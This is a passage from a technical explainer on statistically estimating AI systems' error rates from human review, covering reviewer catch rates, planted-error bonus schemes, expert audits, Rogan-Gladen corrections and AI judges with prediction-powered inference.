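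Bowyer and colleagues accept that normal intervals are usually adequate when their assumptions hold. But they argue that the alternatives are just as easy to compute and no worse in large samples, and that nobody can say in advance how large a sample is large enough. Their title limits the warning to samples of fewer than a few hundred datapoints. That threshold is too low for correction records, as the example above shows with 1,000. Their simulations drew accuracies evenly between 0 and 1, so few had error rates as low as 0.5%. When errors are rare, the number of corrections is a better guide to whether a normal interval can be trusted than the number of datapoints.

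*Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* found that four common intervals, including the normal, exact and Wilson, perform rather similarly once the sample is large enough for a reasonable relative margin of error. By that standard, an evaluator with 3 corrections should focus more on collecting data than on choosing an interval.

Some guarantees hold at any sample size, but the intervals they give are too wide here. Choi and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded values is likely to fall from its expected value. For 2,000 randomly chosen outputs, it gives a half-width of 3.0 points for the correction rate. Dividing by 0.6 gives a half-width of 5.1 points for the error rate.

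#### No corrections at all

With zero corrections, the normal interval contains only 0%, as if the system had been proved perfect. The exact method instead gives an upper limit. If the true correction rate were c, the chance of no corrections among N reviewed outputs would be (1 − c)^N. Setting this to 5% and solving for c gives a one-sided 95% limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or about 3/N. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Jovanovic and Zalenski with recommending this "rule of three" in emergency medicine in 1997.

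If reviewers catch a fraction q of errors and find none in N outputs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/(Nq). For 1,000 outputs and q = 0.6, that limit is 0.5%. Perfect checkers would have to examine 2,995 items without finding an error to put the limit below 0.1%, according to *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026). Reviewers who catch 60% of errors would have to examine 4,992.

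The paper also requires the items to be independent and N to be fixed in advance, because stopping when the results look good calls for a different method. Human reviewers may make no corrections because they approve everything unread, so the limit can be trusted only with evidence that q was well above zero while they reviewed these particular outputs.

### Reviewers who differ from one another

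When one person reviews many outputs, their corrections are correlated. Survey statisticians account for this by multiplying the variance for independent items by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)λ, where m is the number of items in each group and λ is the correlation between items in the same group.

Suppose ten reviewers check 1,000 outputs each, and their catch rates vary around 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The correlation between two outputs checked by the same reviewer is only about 0.0009, because most outputs contain no error to catch. But with 1,000 outputs per reviewer, the design effect is 1.86, and the confidence interval's half-width grows from 0.56 to 0.76 percentage points.

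The evaluator can remove most of this by planting errors for the same ten reviewers. A careless team then lowers both the correction rate and the measured q, and the two effects cancel in their ratio. With 20 planted errors per reviewer, the half-width is about 0.79 points. If ten other reviewers with similarly varied skills check the 200 planted errors instead, the half-width is about 1.07 points.

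Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, shows that an interval can be far too narrow when an evaluator ignores such groups. Qiu compared 100-problem mathematics tests that used either 100 templates with one problem each or ten templates with ten variants each. The standard deviation of the model's score was 2.7 points with 100 templates and 9.2 with ten. Intervals that assumed independence were equally wide in both cases, so with ten templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time. AI errors can also form such groups, for instance when a system misreads every invoice from one supplier.

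The standard remedy is to estimate the variation between groups from the data, but this needs many groups. When Qiu resampled whole templates, coverage was 97% with 50 templates but 85% with ten. In a similar test on programming tasks, coverage was zero when all the tasks came from a single repository, because one repository gives no information about how repositories differ. An organisation with three reviewers would also have too few groups. Qiu did better by using a correlation estimated from earlier results, which restored coverage to between 93% and 98% for the mathematics tests. Past review records with planted errors could provide a similar estimate.

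Bowyer and colleagues also found that the usual correction for groups performed poorly in small samples, while a Bayesian model of the groups did well. But they generated the data from the same model that the Bayesian method assumed, and data from real reviewers won't fit that model as closely.

### Catch rates that drift

Reviewers who tire over several months cause the same problem as those whose attention faded in the afternoon. If q falls steadily from 0.7 to 0.5 and the evaluator plants 200 errors only at the start, the estimated error rate is again 4.3%, with an interval of 3.7% to 4.9%. The interval excludes the true rate of 5%, even though it allows for sampling error in q.

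Planting errors throughout the period again corrects the estimate of the overall error rate, but tracking the rate over time is much harder. If the evaluator divides the 10,000 outputs and 200 planted errors into ten shorter periods, each has 1,000 outputs and 20 planted errors, and the confidence interval for its error rate has a half-width of about 2.5 percentage points.

An evaluator with no recent planted errors can use a range for q, the share of errors that reviewers catch, as in Stoye's bounds. Here the range is 0.5 to 0.7, and sampling error alone puts the correction rate between 2.67% and 3.33%. Dividing the lower limit by 0.7 and the upper limit by 0.5 gives an error rate between 3.8% and 6.7%.

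### Intervals for regression coefficients

Theorem 5.6 of Yin and colleagues extends the result to quantities that minimise an average loss, a measure of how badly a model fits. In ordinary regression the loss is the squared gap between the actual and the fitted value. Each output contributes the loss calculated with the AI system's answer f, plus the change in loss from using the reviewed answer Y, multiplied by the same weight as before. The coefficients that minimise the total are again approximately normal, with variance

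H⁻¹VH⁻¹/n.

V is the variance of one output's weighted slope, which measures how strongly that output influences the estimated coefficients. H is the curvature of the average loss at the true coefficients. When the loss is sharply curved, the estimates have a small variance. The theorem assumes that the loss is smooth, that the sampling rule stabilizes as the data grow and that the estimates converge to the true coefficients.

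Yin and colleagues used the theorem in their simulation with Californian incomes to estimate how income changes with age, holding sex constant. A wrong q biases a coefficient just as it biases the average answer. If income rises by $1,000 per year of age but the AI system's answers show a rise of $800, using a q of 0.8 when the correct value is 0.6 gives an estimate of $950. With enough data, the interval around that estimate will exclude $1,000.

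## How should reviewers be paid and a review budget spent?

When an AI system is rarely wrong, reviewers paid for correct final outputs gain almost nothing by looking for errors. Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers a bonus for each planted error they catch, so that looking for errors is worthwhile no matter how rare real ones are. In their model, this keeps the catch rate q up at a fixed cost. They tested the scheme only in simulations. Other kinds of bonus have changed accuracy very little in experiments with real people.

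### Why accurate AI makes careful review expensive

Reviewers may check less carefully when the AI system is good. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes Ethan Mollick's account of an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications. Recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a low-quality AI or none.

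*Counting the Bandages* (2026) found a similar effect in an AI model that checked financial drafts for planted errors by looking up figures. Telling the model that 3% of drafts were wrong, when the true share was 30%, reduced its checking by about seven lookups per draft. The model caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine.

Yin and colleagues describe a reviewer's effort as a number e from 0 (accepting everything unread) to 1 (catching every error). The catch rate q(e) and the reviewer's cost of effort c(e) both rise with e. Their examples use q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, so catching 60% of errors costs the reviewer 0.18 units of money per output.

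Suppose an organisation pays R for each output that is correct after review. Effort makes a difference only when the AI system is wrong, so the reviewer's expected pay per output, minus the cost of effort, is

R[1 − ε(1 − e)] − e²/2.

This is highest when e = Rε. To get a catch rate of 0.6, the organisation must therefore set R at 0.6/ε.

| Error rate ε | Pay per correct output | Expected pay with careful review | Expected pay for accepting everything |
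|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12 | 11.76 | 11.40 |
| 0.5% | 120 | 119.76 | 119.40 |
| 0.05% | 1,200 | 1,199.76 | 1,199.40 |

Careful review earns only 0.36 more than no review in each case, and the rest of the pay rewards the reviewer for the AI system's accuracy. Spot checks don't help, because if the organisation checks one output in ten and pays only for those, R has to be ten times larger to have the same effect.

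Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon named this problem the human-AI contracting paradox in 2025. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative says organisations may respond by delaying the adoption of better AI, stopping review and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. It recommends AI systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look.

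The paradox arises only if pay can't be negative, which Yin and colleagues also assume. An organisation could pay 1 per output and fine the reviewer 12 for each error left in the finished work. At an error rate of 5% and a catch rate of 0.6, the expected fine is only 0.24 per output, and the reviewer has the same incentive to look. But at an error rate of 0.5% the fine would have to be 120, and few people would accept a job in which one missed error cost them the pay for 120 outputs.

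### Do the impossibility theorems hold?

Yin and colleagues generalise the paradox in two theorems. Theorem 3.1 applies when pay is linear, meaning each correct output adds a fixed amount, and reviewers care only about their average earnings. Keeping their effort above a level e_min then requires expected pay of at least C/ε, where C depends on e_min. In the table above, for example, pay rises tenfold each time the error rate falls by a factor of ten.

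Theorem 3.2 covers any pay rule that depends only on which final outputs are correct and never pays less for more correct ones. Such rules include bonuses for high overall accuracy and pay for agreeing with other reviewers. The theorem states that expected pay must be at least

μ⁻¹(C log(1/ε)),

where μ(w) is the value that the reviewer places on an amount of money w, and μ⁻¹ converts that value back into money. For reviewers who care only about average earnings, the bound is simply C log(1/ε).

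The proof for such reviewers has four steps.

1. Let x = 1 − ε(1 − q) be the share of outputs that are correct after review, and let w(x) be the expected pay.
2. A little more effort raises x by ε times the increase in q. The reviewer will make that effort only if εq′(e)w′(x) ≥ c′(e), where a prime marks a rate of change.
3. Since ε = (1 − x)/(1 − q), this means that w′(x) ≥ C/(1 − x), with C = c′(e)(1 − q)/q′(e).
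4. If this holds at every error rate, adding up the increases in w shows that pay grows at least as fast as C log(1/ε).

The fourth step assumes that the organisation uses the same pay rule at every error rate. The theorem's statement omits this restriction, but the bound fails without it.

Suppose the organisation groups outputs into batches of 1/ε and pays the reviewer a prize for a batch only if every output in it is correct after review. A batch contains one error on average, however accurate the AI system is, so the reviewer's effort always has about the same effect on the chance of winning. The table shows the prize that makes a catch rate of 0.6 the reviewer's best choice. At that catch rate, C in the theorem is 0.24.

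| Error rate ε | Batch size | Prize | Chance of winning | Expected pay per output | Minimum according to Theorem 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 17.6 | 67% | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| 0.5% | 200 | 179 | 67% | 0.60 | 1.27 |
| 0.05% | 2,000 | 1,790 | 67% | 0.60 | 1.82 |

Expected pay stays at about 0.6 while the supposed minimum keeps rising. Theorem 3.1 avoids this problem because its proof works separately at each error rate.

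Batch prizes are still impractical for measuring the error rate ε, because the organisation has to know ε to choose the batch size. If it expects an error rate of 5% and the true rate is 0.5%, reviewers will catch only about 8% of errors. The organisation must also establish the right answer for every output in a batch before paying. Theorem 3.2 therefore shows that no single accuracy-based rule can keep reviewers attentive cheaply as the AI system improves, but it does not show that every such rule must become expensive.

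### A bonus for catching planted errors

In the planted-error scheme, the organisation plants errors in a share ρ of the reviewed items and pays a bonus b for each one that the reviewer corrects, so the bonus doesn't depend on the AI system's accuracy. The usual practice is instead to mix in questions with known answers. The AI system answers these normally, so a reviewer who accepts its answer is usually right.

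Reviewers can't tell in advance which items carry planted errors, so they choose the same effort for all of them. The expected value of the bonus per item, minus the cost of effort, is

ρμ(b)q(e) − c(e).

Reviewers do best by increasing their effort until the gain from a little more equals its cost. This gives the condition in Theorem 4.1 of Yin and colleagues:

ρμ(b)q′(e) = c′(e).

| Term | Meaning |
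|---|---|
| ρ | the chance that an item carries a planted error |
| μ(b) | the value of the bonus to the reviewer |
| q′(e) | how much the catch rate rises with a little more effort |
| c′(e) | how much the cost to the reviewer rises with a little more effort |

The condition does not depend on the AI system's error rate. With q(e) = e, c(e) = e²/2 and μ(b) = b, it becomes e = ρb. An organisation that plants errors in 10% of items (ρ = 0.1) and pays a bonus of 6 for each one caught (b = 6) gets a catch rate of 0.6. Its expected bonus cost is 0.1 × 6 × 0.6 = 0.36 per item, on top of base pay, whether the AI system is wrong 5% of the time or 0.05%.

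According to the theorem, this guarantees some effort on every task, but this holds only if the bonus is large enough. If even a quick glance is a real burden, reviewers will do nothing unless ρμ(b)q′(0) is greater than c′(0). The theorem as published allows a bonus of zero, which would give reviewers no incentive.

More seriously, the model leaves out false corrections. On yes-or-no tasks, a reviewer who reverses every answer without reading it will catch every planted error. With the numbers above, that reviewer earns 0.6 per item for no effort, while an honest one earns 0.36 and puts in effort worth 0.18. The reversed answers would be useless for estimating the error rate.

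The organisation can prevent this by also including outputs it knows are right and deducting money when a reviewer changes them. If these make up another 10% of items and the reviewer loses 6 for each one changed, reversing everything earns nothing on average. The evaluator can also use these items to measure the false-correction rate, which it needs anyway.

### How many errors to plant

Planting more errors makes reviewers look harder, but it also leaves fewer reviews for real outputs. Example 5.4 of Yin and colleagues finds the best balance when the bonus is fixed. Each reviewed item costs base pay w₀ plus an expected bonus of ρbq(e), or ρ²b² in the simple model. If planting costs almost nothing, the best share is

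ρ = [−w₀ + √(w₀(w₀ + b²))]/b².

With base pay of 1 and a bonus of 2, this is (−1 + √5)/4, or about 0.31, and the reviewer's effort is 2 × 0.31, or about 0.62. The table shows what a budget of 2,000 buys at different values of ρ. The last column is the number of real outputs reviewed times the catch rate, which is how many outputs perfect reviewers would have to check for the same precision.

| Share planted ρ | Catch rate q | Cost per item | Items reviewed | Real outputs reviewed | Equivalent perfect checks |
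|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.04 | 1,923 | 1,731 | 346 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.16 | 1,724 | 1,379 | 552 |
| 0.31 | 0.62 | 1.38 | 1,447 | 1,000 | 618 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.64 | 1,220 | 732 | 585 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |

Planting errors in 10% of items gives the most reviews of real outputs, but the reviewers barely look. At 50%, they catch everything but spend half their time on planted errors. Any share between 20% and 40% comes within about 11% of the best result, so an organisation doesn't need to set it precisely. If each planted error costs 1 to prepare, the same as the base pay for an item, the best share falls only to 29%.

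Planting errors in almost a third of items is the best choice only because the bonus is fixed at 2. If the share of items with planted errors, ρ, is fixed instead, as in Example 5.5, the best bonus is √w₀/ρ, where w₀ is base pay, and it produces an effort of √w₀. With base pay of 1, reviewers then make full effort at a total cost of 2 per item, whatever the value of ρ. (The formula doesn't apply when base pay is above 1, because it would give an effort above the maximum.) A budget of 2,000 therefore pays for 1,000 items. About 690 of these are real outputs if ρ is 0.31 and the bonus is 3.2, compared with 990 if ρ is 0.01 and the bonus is 100.

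An organisation that could set both numbers would therefore plant almost no errors and pay enormous bonuses. The examples don't show this because each keeps one of the two numbers fixed. In practice, people may not respond to a large but very rare bonus as the model assumes. The organisation also needs enough planted errors to measure q, and 1% of 1,000 items is only ten.

### Which outputs to review

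An evaluator should review outputs more often where errors are more likely, but less than proportionally. Yin and colleagues find that the probability π of sampling an output for review should be proportional to the square root of τ, the expected squared difference between the AI system's answer and the true one.

If q and ρ are the same for every output, the variance of the estimate depends on the sum of τ/π over all outputs. Raising one output's π slightly reduces that sum by τ/π² times the increase. If this reduction were larger for some outputs than for others, the evaluator could improve the estimate by moving reviews to them. The best allocation therefore makes τ/π² the same for every output, so π is proportional to √τ.

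For yes-or-no outputs, τ is the chance that the output is wrong. In the earlier example, 15% of the 2,000 difficult outputs and 2.5% of the other 8,000 are wrong, a ratio of 6. The best sampling ratio is therefore √6, or about 2.4. With 2,000 reviews and q = 0.6, the choice of sampling ratio affects the 95% confidence interval as follows.

| Sampling rule | Difficult outputs reviewed | Other outputs reviewed | Half-width of the interval |
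|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chance for all | 400 | 1,600 | 1.26 points |
| Proportional to the square root | 760 | 1,240 | 1.15 |
| Proportional to the chance of error | 1,200 | 800 | 1.26 |

Sampling outputs in direct proportion to their chance of error is no better than sampling them all with equal probability. It gives a precise count of errors among difficult outputs, but it samples so few of the easier ones that each correction among them stands for many errors, which cancels the gain in precision.

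The rule changes when reviewers catch some errors more easily than others. The variance then depends on the sum of τ/(πq), so π should be proportional to √(τ/q). In the earlier example of two departments with the same error rate but catch rates of 0.9 and 0.15, the evaluator should sample the second department about 2.4 times as heavily as the first.

Organisations often send reviewers only the outputs that the AI system is unsure about. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with an AI system that checked whether 1,918 sentences written by a language model were accurate. The system judged 87.7% of them correctly. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, and the majority vote of human raters was right 71.3%. Using the human verdicts for those 280 raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

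This improved the finished work but would be a poor way to measure the AI system. Its accuracy figures imply about 236 errors in total, only about 111 of them in the uncertain sentences. More than half of the errors were in sentences that no reviewer would see, so no weighting could recover them. Under the square-root rule, an evaluator would sample the uncertain sentences about 2.3 times as heavily as the rest and still review some of each.

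### The two simulated experiments

Yin and colleagues tested the whole scheme on two datasets where the true answers were already known. The first was a Pew Research Center survey taken after the 2020 US election. The goal was to estimate approval rates for Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's post-election messages, using a machine-learning model that predicted each person's approval from age, gender and other characteristics. The second was a protein dataset, used to estimate how strongly a chemical change called phosphorylation is associated with regions that have no fixed structure. The AI system AlphaFold can predict these regions, but imperfectly.

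The experiments compared the new method with three others:

- uniform sampling, which gives every item the same chance of review
- the active sampling method of Zrnic and Candès, which favours items where the model is unsure
- a "classical" method, which the main text describes as using AI predictions alone and the appendix describes as using human labels without them

Yin and colleagues assumed that the payments in the uniform and active methods produced an effort of 0.8, and they corrected both estimates for missed errors. Every method's confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. The new method gave narrower intervals for the same budget. To reach the same width, it needed about 80% less money in the survey experiment and about 70% less in the protein experiment.

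All the reviewers were simulated. They caught errors at random and made no false corrections, so they met the estimator's assumptions. Their effort followed the formula e = ρb. The results therefore show how much the scheme would save if people responded to bonuses exactly as modeled.

The savings also depend on how much reviewers are paid under each method. The paper doesn't report the base pay, the share of planted errors or the pay assumed for the other methods, so the following figures are illustrative and not from the paper. With base pay of 0.64, a reviewer effort of 0.8 costs a total of 1.28 per item under the new method. If reviewers under the other methods were paid only for correct final outputs and a fifth of the AI predictions were wrong, the same effort would cost 3.84. That difference alone would cut the cost of each review by two-thirds.

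Algorithm 1, the paper's step-by-step procedure, also leaves the bonuses out of the budget. It sets the cost of each reviewed item at w₀ + ρk, where k is the cost of planting one error, but the algorithm's own bonus rule adds an expected w₀ per item. With base pay of 1 and negligible planting costs, an organisation with a budget of 2,000 would order 2,000 reviews and then owe its reviewers about 4,000. The mathematics in Example 5.5 uses the correct figure of 2w₀. The revised version of the paper did not fix the algorithm.

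If the experiments used the algorithm's cost and counted the other methods' costs in full, the new method cost about twice as much as reported. Its savings would then be about 60% in the survey experiment and 40% in the protein experiment.

There is also a smaller error in the paper's budget equation, which adds ρk only once for the whole project even though k is defined as a cost per planted error. The full cost of a reviewed item is w₀ + ρbq(e) + ρk.

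### How real people respond to bonuses

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, tested bonuses with 180 people who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, they saw an AI system's answer and confidence, then either accepted the answer or classified the image themselves. One group earned £0.06 for every right answer. A second earned £0.03, plus a £0.03 bonus if they had classified the image themselves. A third also earned £0.03 but could get a £0.06 bonus only on images where the AI system had low confidence.

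| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer outright | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Chose to classify the image, then gave the AI's answer | 17% | 45% | 32% |
| Right answers overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Right answers on images where people usually beat the AI | 50% | 48% | 57% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The bonus on every image changed what people clicked much more than how well they judged. Some people who gave the AI's answer may have reached it independently, but several participants wrote that they had chosen to "solve" images just to collect the bonus. If the bonus is paid only for planted errors, reviewers can't earn it by giving the AI's answer, because that answer is always wrong on those items.

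The targeted bonus worked better, though it raised overall accuracy by only one percentage point and people completed fewer images. It also made their attention uneven. They accepted the AI's answer outright on 10% of the images that carried a bonus and 45% of those that did not. An organisation that targets bonuses should measure the catch rate separately for outputs with and without a bonus.

In the emissions experiment, a bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference. The bonus rewarded correct verdicts in general, so the result doesn't show how people would respond to a bonus for catching planted errors.

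People also take care for reasons other than money. Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that systems for collecting human data often favour speed and scale at the expense of people's own motivation. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models how workers' mistaken beliefs about an AI system's ability affect their effort. The planted-error scheme also depends on reviewers' beliefs, because it assumes that they know the share of planted errors and respond to it rationally.

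Pay can raise the catch rate only where extra effort helps. Holstein and colleagues cite research on online workers by Ho and colleagues, who found that performance pay improved quality only on tasks where more effort produces better work. A bonus might make the workers who checked emissions figures compare digits more carefully. It is less likely to help them catch errors that broke the definitions, because that required understanding the accounting rules. For those errors, training or a more expert reviewer may be a better use of the money.

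## When is another method better?

The simplest alternative to weighting is to have experts recheck a random sample of the outputs that reviewers accepted. This expert audit works even if the catch rate q is unknown or varies from error to error, and it is less affected by false corrections. But it needs experts who are almost always right, and it takes many checks when errors are rare. An AI judge can do some of the experts' checking, though in recent tests it seldom saved them much work.

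### An expert audit of accepted outputs

In the running example, reviewers correct 300 outputs and accept 9,700, of which 200 are wrong. If experts check a random 1,000 of the accepted outputs, they will find about 21 errors. That is 2.1% of the sample, which scales up to about 200 errors among all 9,700. Adding the 300 corrections gives 500 errors, or 5%. In general,

estimated errors = corrections + accepted outputs × share of audited outputs that are wrong.

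The catch rate q does not appear in this formula because experts count the missed errors directly. In the earlier example with 100 errors that reviewers could never catch, planted errors gave an estimate of 400. An audit by experts who can find those errors gives the correct total of 500.

For this batch, the 95% confidence interval has a half-width of about 0.85 points. It falls to 0.81 after adjusting for the 1,000 accepted outputs whose status the experts have settled. If the experts ignored the corrections and checked 1,000 of all 10,000 outputs, the half-width would be 1.28 points. The corrections are therefore useful even to an evaluator who knows nothing about q.

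Planting 200 errors gives a half-width of about 0.67 points, and experts would have to check about 1,400 outputs to match it. Planted errors are therefore cheaper if each costs less than seven expert checks. That cost includes finding the right answer, writing a convincing error and paying the reviewer who sees it. The advantage grows as errors become rarer. If only 50 of the 10,000 outputs are wrong, 200 planted errors give a half-width of 0.13 points, and matching that takes about 3,200 expert checks.

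This comparison covers only random variation. Planted errors can also bias the estimate if they are easier to catch than real ones. The audit avoids this risk because the experts look at real errors.

An organisation can also use one audit to measure q for later batches. If experts find 21 errors, the estimated total is 504 and q is 300/504, or about 0.6. The exact interval for the audit result puts q between 0.49 and 0.70. This range applies to later corrections as long as the reviewers and the mix of errors stay the same.

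Experts can audit some groups of outputs more heavily than others, but a poor allocation makes the estimate worse. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of 8,000 answers by GPT-5.5 to MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult multiple-choice questions, and grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence. With 200 checks, the estimated error rate was typically off by 4.56 percentage points if every group got the same number of checks and by 2.46 points if each got a number proportional to its size. A simple random sample would typically have been off by about 2.8 points. Equal allocation did badly because most answers were in a few groups, which got too few checks.

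### Experts who make mistakes

If the experts catch only 80% of the errors that reviewers missed, the audit gives 300 + 160 = 460 errors, or 4.6%. This could realistically happen, because the errors left after review are likely to be the hard ones.

False alarms distort the estimate more. If experts wrongly reject 1% of the 9,500 correct outputs, the estimate rises by 95 errors, to almost 6%. A second expert could catch these false alarms with little work by rechecking every flagged output. In an audit of 1,000 outputs, the experts would flag about 30, some 10 of them wrongly. Finding the errors that the first expert missed would require rechecking the other 970.

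Choi and colleagues show that an evaluator who knows the experts' error rates can correct for them, but the correction makes the estimate less precise. If nobody knows these rates, one verdict per output is not enough to determine the AI system's error rate.

Another remedy is to collect several imperfect verdicts on each item. Nakamura (2025), in *Surrogate Representation Inference for Noisy Text and Image Annotations*, proves that this can work if annotators' mistakes do not depend on what the text contains. The paper's example is a study of US Congress speeches about immigration, where coders judging the tone of a passage reached an agreement score of only about 0.5 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But some errors in AI outputs are hard for everyone to see, which violates Nakamura's assumption.

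### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Suppose the evaluator has no experts to audit the outputs, and reviewers make false corrections. Let c be the share of reviewed outputs that reviewers change and a the chance that they change a right one. Then

c = qε + a(1 − ε) = a + (q − a)ε.

Solving for ε gives the Rogan–Gladen formula from earlier, now written for the error rate:

ε̂ = (c − a)/(q − a).

Subtracting a removes the changes that reviewers would make even if the AI system were never wrong. Dividing by q − a scales up what remains. With 1% false corrections, reviewers in the running example change 395 outputs, so

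ε̂ = (0.0395 − 0.01)/(0.6 − 0.01) = 0.0295/0.59 = 5%.

If reviewers never change right outputs, the formula reduces to c/q.

The formula can give a negative error rate, which happens whenever c is smaller than the assumed a.

Statisticians call the difference q − a Youden's J. The smaller J is, the more a wrong value of a changes the estimate. If J is 0.1, overstating a by one percentage point lowers the estimate by about ten points.

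An expert audit handles false corrections more efficiently than Rogan–Gladen. Experts check all 395 changed outputs, discard the 95 false corrections, and audit 1,000 of the accepted outputs as before. These 1,395 checks give a half-width of about 0.8 points. Rogan–Gladen gives a half-width of about 0.95 points for the same batch, even with 200 planted errors and 3,000 outputs known to be right.

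### A second AI as judge

An AI judge can check every output at little cost, but its raw results are misleading. Suppose it accepts 90% of right outputs and 30% of wrong ones, as in a simulation by Lee and colleagues. For a system that is right 95% of the time, the judge would reject 13% of outputs, although only 5% are wrong.

Lee and colleagues applied the Rogan–Gladen formula to judges, estimating q and a from outputs that people had also labelled. They tested it on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two AI responses. For six models, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time.

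Since people have to label some outputs anyway, the evaluator could simply use those labels to estimate the error rate. Lee and colleagues work out when the judge is worth adding. If it is equally accurate on right and wrong outputs, with accuracy k, and can check unlimited outputs, the corrected estimate is more precise than the labels alone when

ε(1 − ε) > k(1 − k)/(2k − 1)².

When the system's error rate is 50%, the judge must be right more than 85% of the time. At an error rate of 5%, it must be right about 95.8% of the time, and at 0.5%, about 99.5%. When errors are rare, the judge has to be at least as accurate as the system it checks.

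Choi and colleagues tested how often real models meet such a standard, allowing for different accuracy on right and wrong answers. Eight models judged one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, giving 56 pairs of judge and judged model. The judge reduced the number of human labels needed for a given precision in only six pairs. In the best pair, GPT-5.5 judged Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, which reduced the labels needed by about 31%. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it as the judge required four times as many labels as a direct audit. On MMMU-Pro, a similar test with images, no judge reduced the number of labels needed.

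Running the judge also costs money. At October 2026 prices, the six successful pairs saved money only if a human label cost more than $0.09 to $21.55, depending on the pair. These figures favour the judges, because they leave out the cost of finding enough right and wrong answers for calibration.

#### A more efficient correction

The results of Choi and colleagues apply to the Rogan–Gladen correction. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare it with prediction-powered inference, which uses human labels on a random sample to correct the judge's average mistake. They prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise unless the judge is perfect. A tuned version, PPI++, is more precise still because it adjusts the weight given to the judge. That weight can be zero, so with enough data a poor judge can't make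 the estimate worse than one based only on the human labels.

For example, suppose experts label 1,000 random outputs from a system with a 5% error rate, and a judge checks an unlimited number of other outputs. The judge catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct outputs.

| Method | Half-width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 1.35 points |
| Judge with Rogan–Gladen | 1.90 |
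| Judge with prediction-powered inference | 1.47 |
| Judge with PPI++ | 1.10 |

The same judge can make the estimate better or worse, depending on the correction. With PPI++, the judge replaces about a third of the expert labels.

Human reviewers' corrections can replace the AI judge's flags in these formulas. The reviewers in the running example catch only 60% of errors, but because they make no false corrections, their record explains 59% of the variation in which outputs are wrong, compared with 33% for the AI judge's flags. For yes-or-no verdicts, the expert audit described above is as precise as PPI++ in large samples, so an evaluator who already has a good correction record doesn't need a more elaborate formula.

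Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on human preferences between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. They used a random tenth of the comparisons, between 40 and 50 for each pair of models, to calibrate two AI judges. The 90% intervals for Claude's share of wins had these average widths, where 1 would cover every possible value:

- 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan–Gladen
- 0.35 to 0.44 with prediction-powered inference
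- 0.27 to 0.30 with PPI++

The 40 to 50 human labels alone would give an interval about 0.25 wide by the usual formula. The judges, whose J values were only 0.14 to 0.46, therefore added nothing useful here, even with the best correction.

#### When calibration comes from different data

Rogan–Gladen has an important advantage over prediction-powered inference because it stays unbiased when the calibration set has a different error rate from the outputs under evaluation. Lee and colleagues show that this holds as long as the judge has the same chance of misjudging a right output in both sets, and the same chance of misjudging a wrong one.

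Prediction-powered inference can overestimate the error rate when the calibration set contains planted errors. Suppose the set has 200 planted errors and 200 correct outputs, and reviewers catch 60% of the errors and change 1% of the correct outputs. The share of wrong outputs in the set is then 19.5 points higher than the share that reviewers change. If reviewers change 3.95% of the system's ordinary outputs, prediction-powered inference would add 19.5 points and report an error rate of more than 23%, while Rogan–Gladen would report 5%.

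But a judge may be better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had AI judges check answers by two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, one judge had a J of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Using one calibration for both models could make the more accurate model appear worse, with a confidence interval that excluded the true value.

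Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and checking whether the difference between the J values is compatible with zero. Passing this check does not prove that sharing is safe. The check also requires labels for every model, which removes much of the saving.

Another approach estimates the judge's error rates and the system's accuracy together. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) does this with a constrained maximum-likelihood method, which can also let the judge's reliability vary between groups of outputs.

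### When the question is where errors occur

An evaluator may want to know whether errors become more common in longer documents or in a particular department. Design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, was built for questions like this. It works in four steps:

1. Experts label a sample of items, drawn with probabilities that the researcher sets.
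2. A model learns to predict the expert label from the automated label and other features. The researcher splits the data so that no item's prediction comes from a model trained on that item.
3. The doubly robust formula from earlier combines the prediction and any expert label into a corrected label for each item.
4. The researcher runs an ordinary regression on the corrected labels.

Because the researcher knows the sampling probabilities, the regression is reliable in large samples even if the predictions are poor. In human review, the correction indicator D could serve as the automated label.

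Egami and colleagues tested design-based supervised learning on 18 datasets. In one, a language model labelled texts as misinformation or not and was right 78% of the time. The share of misinformation estimated from its raw labels was off by 9 percentage points, and the 95% interval almost never contained the true share. With 100 expert labels, design-based supervised learning removed the bias and had a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the expert labels alone. Where the language model was much less accurate, the method was about as accurate as the expert labels alone.

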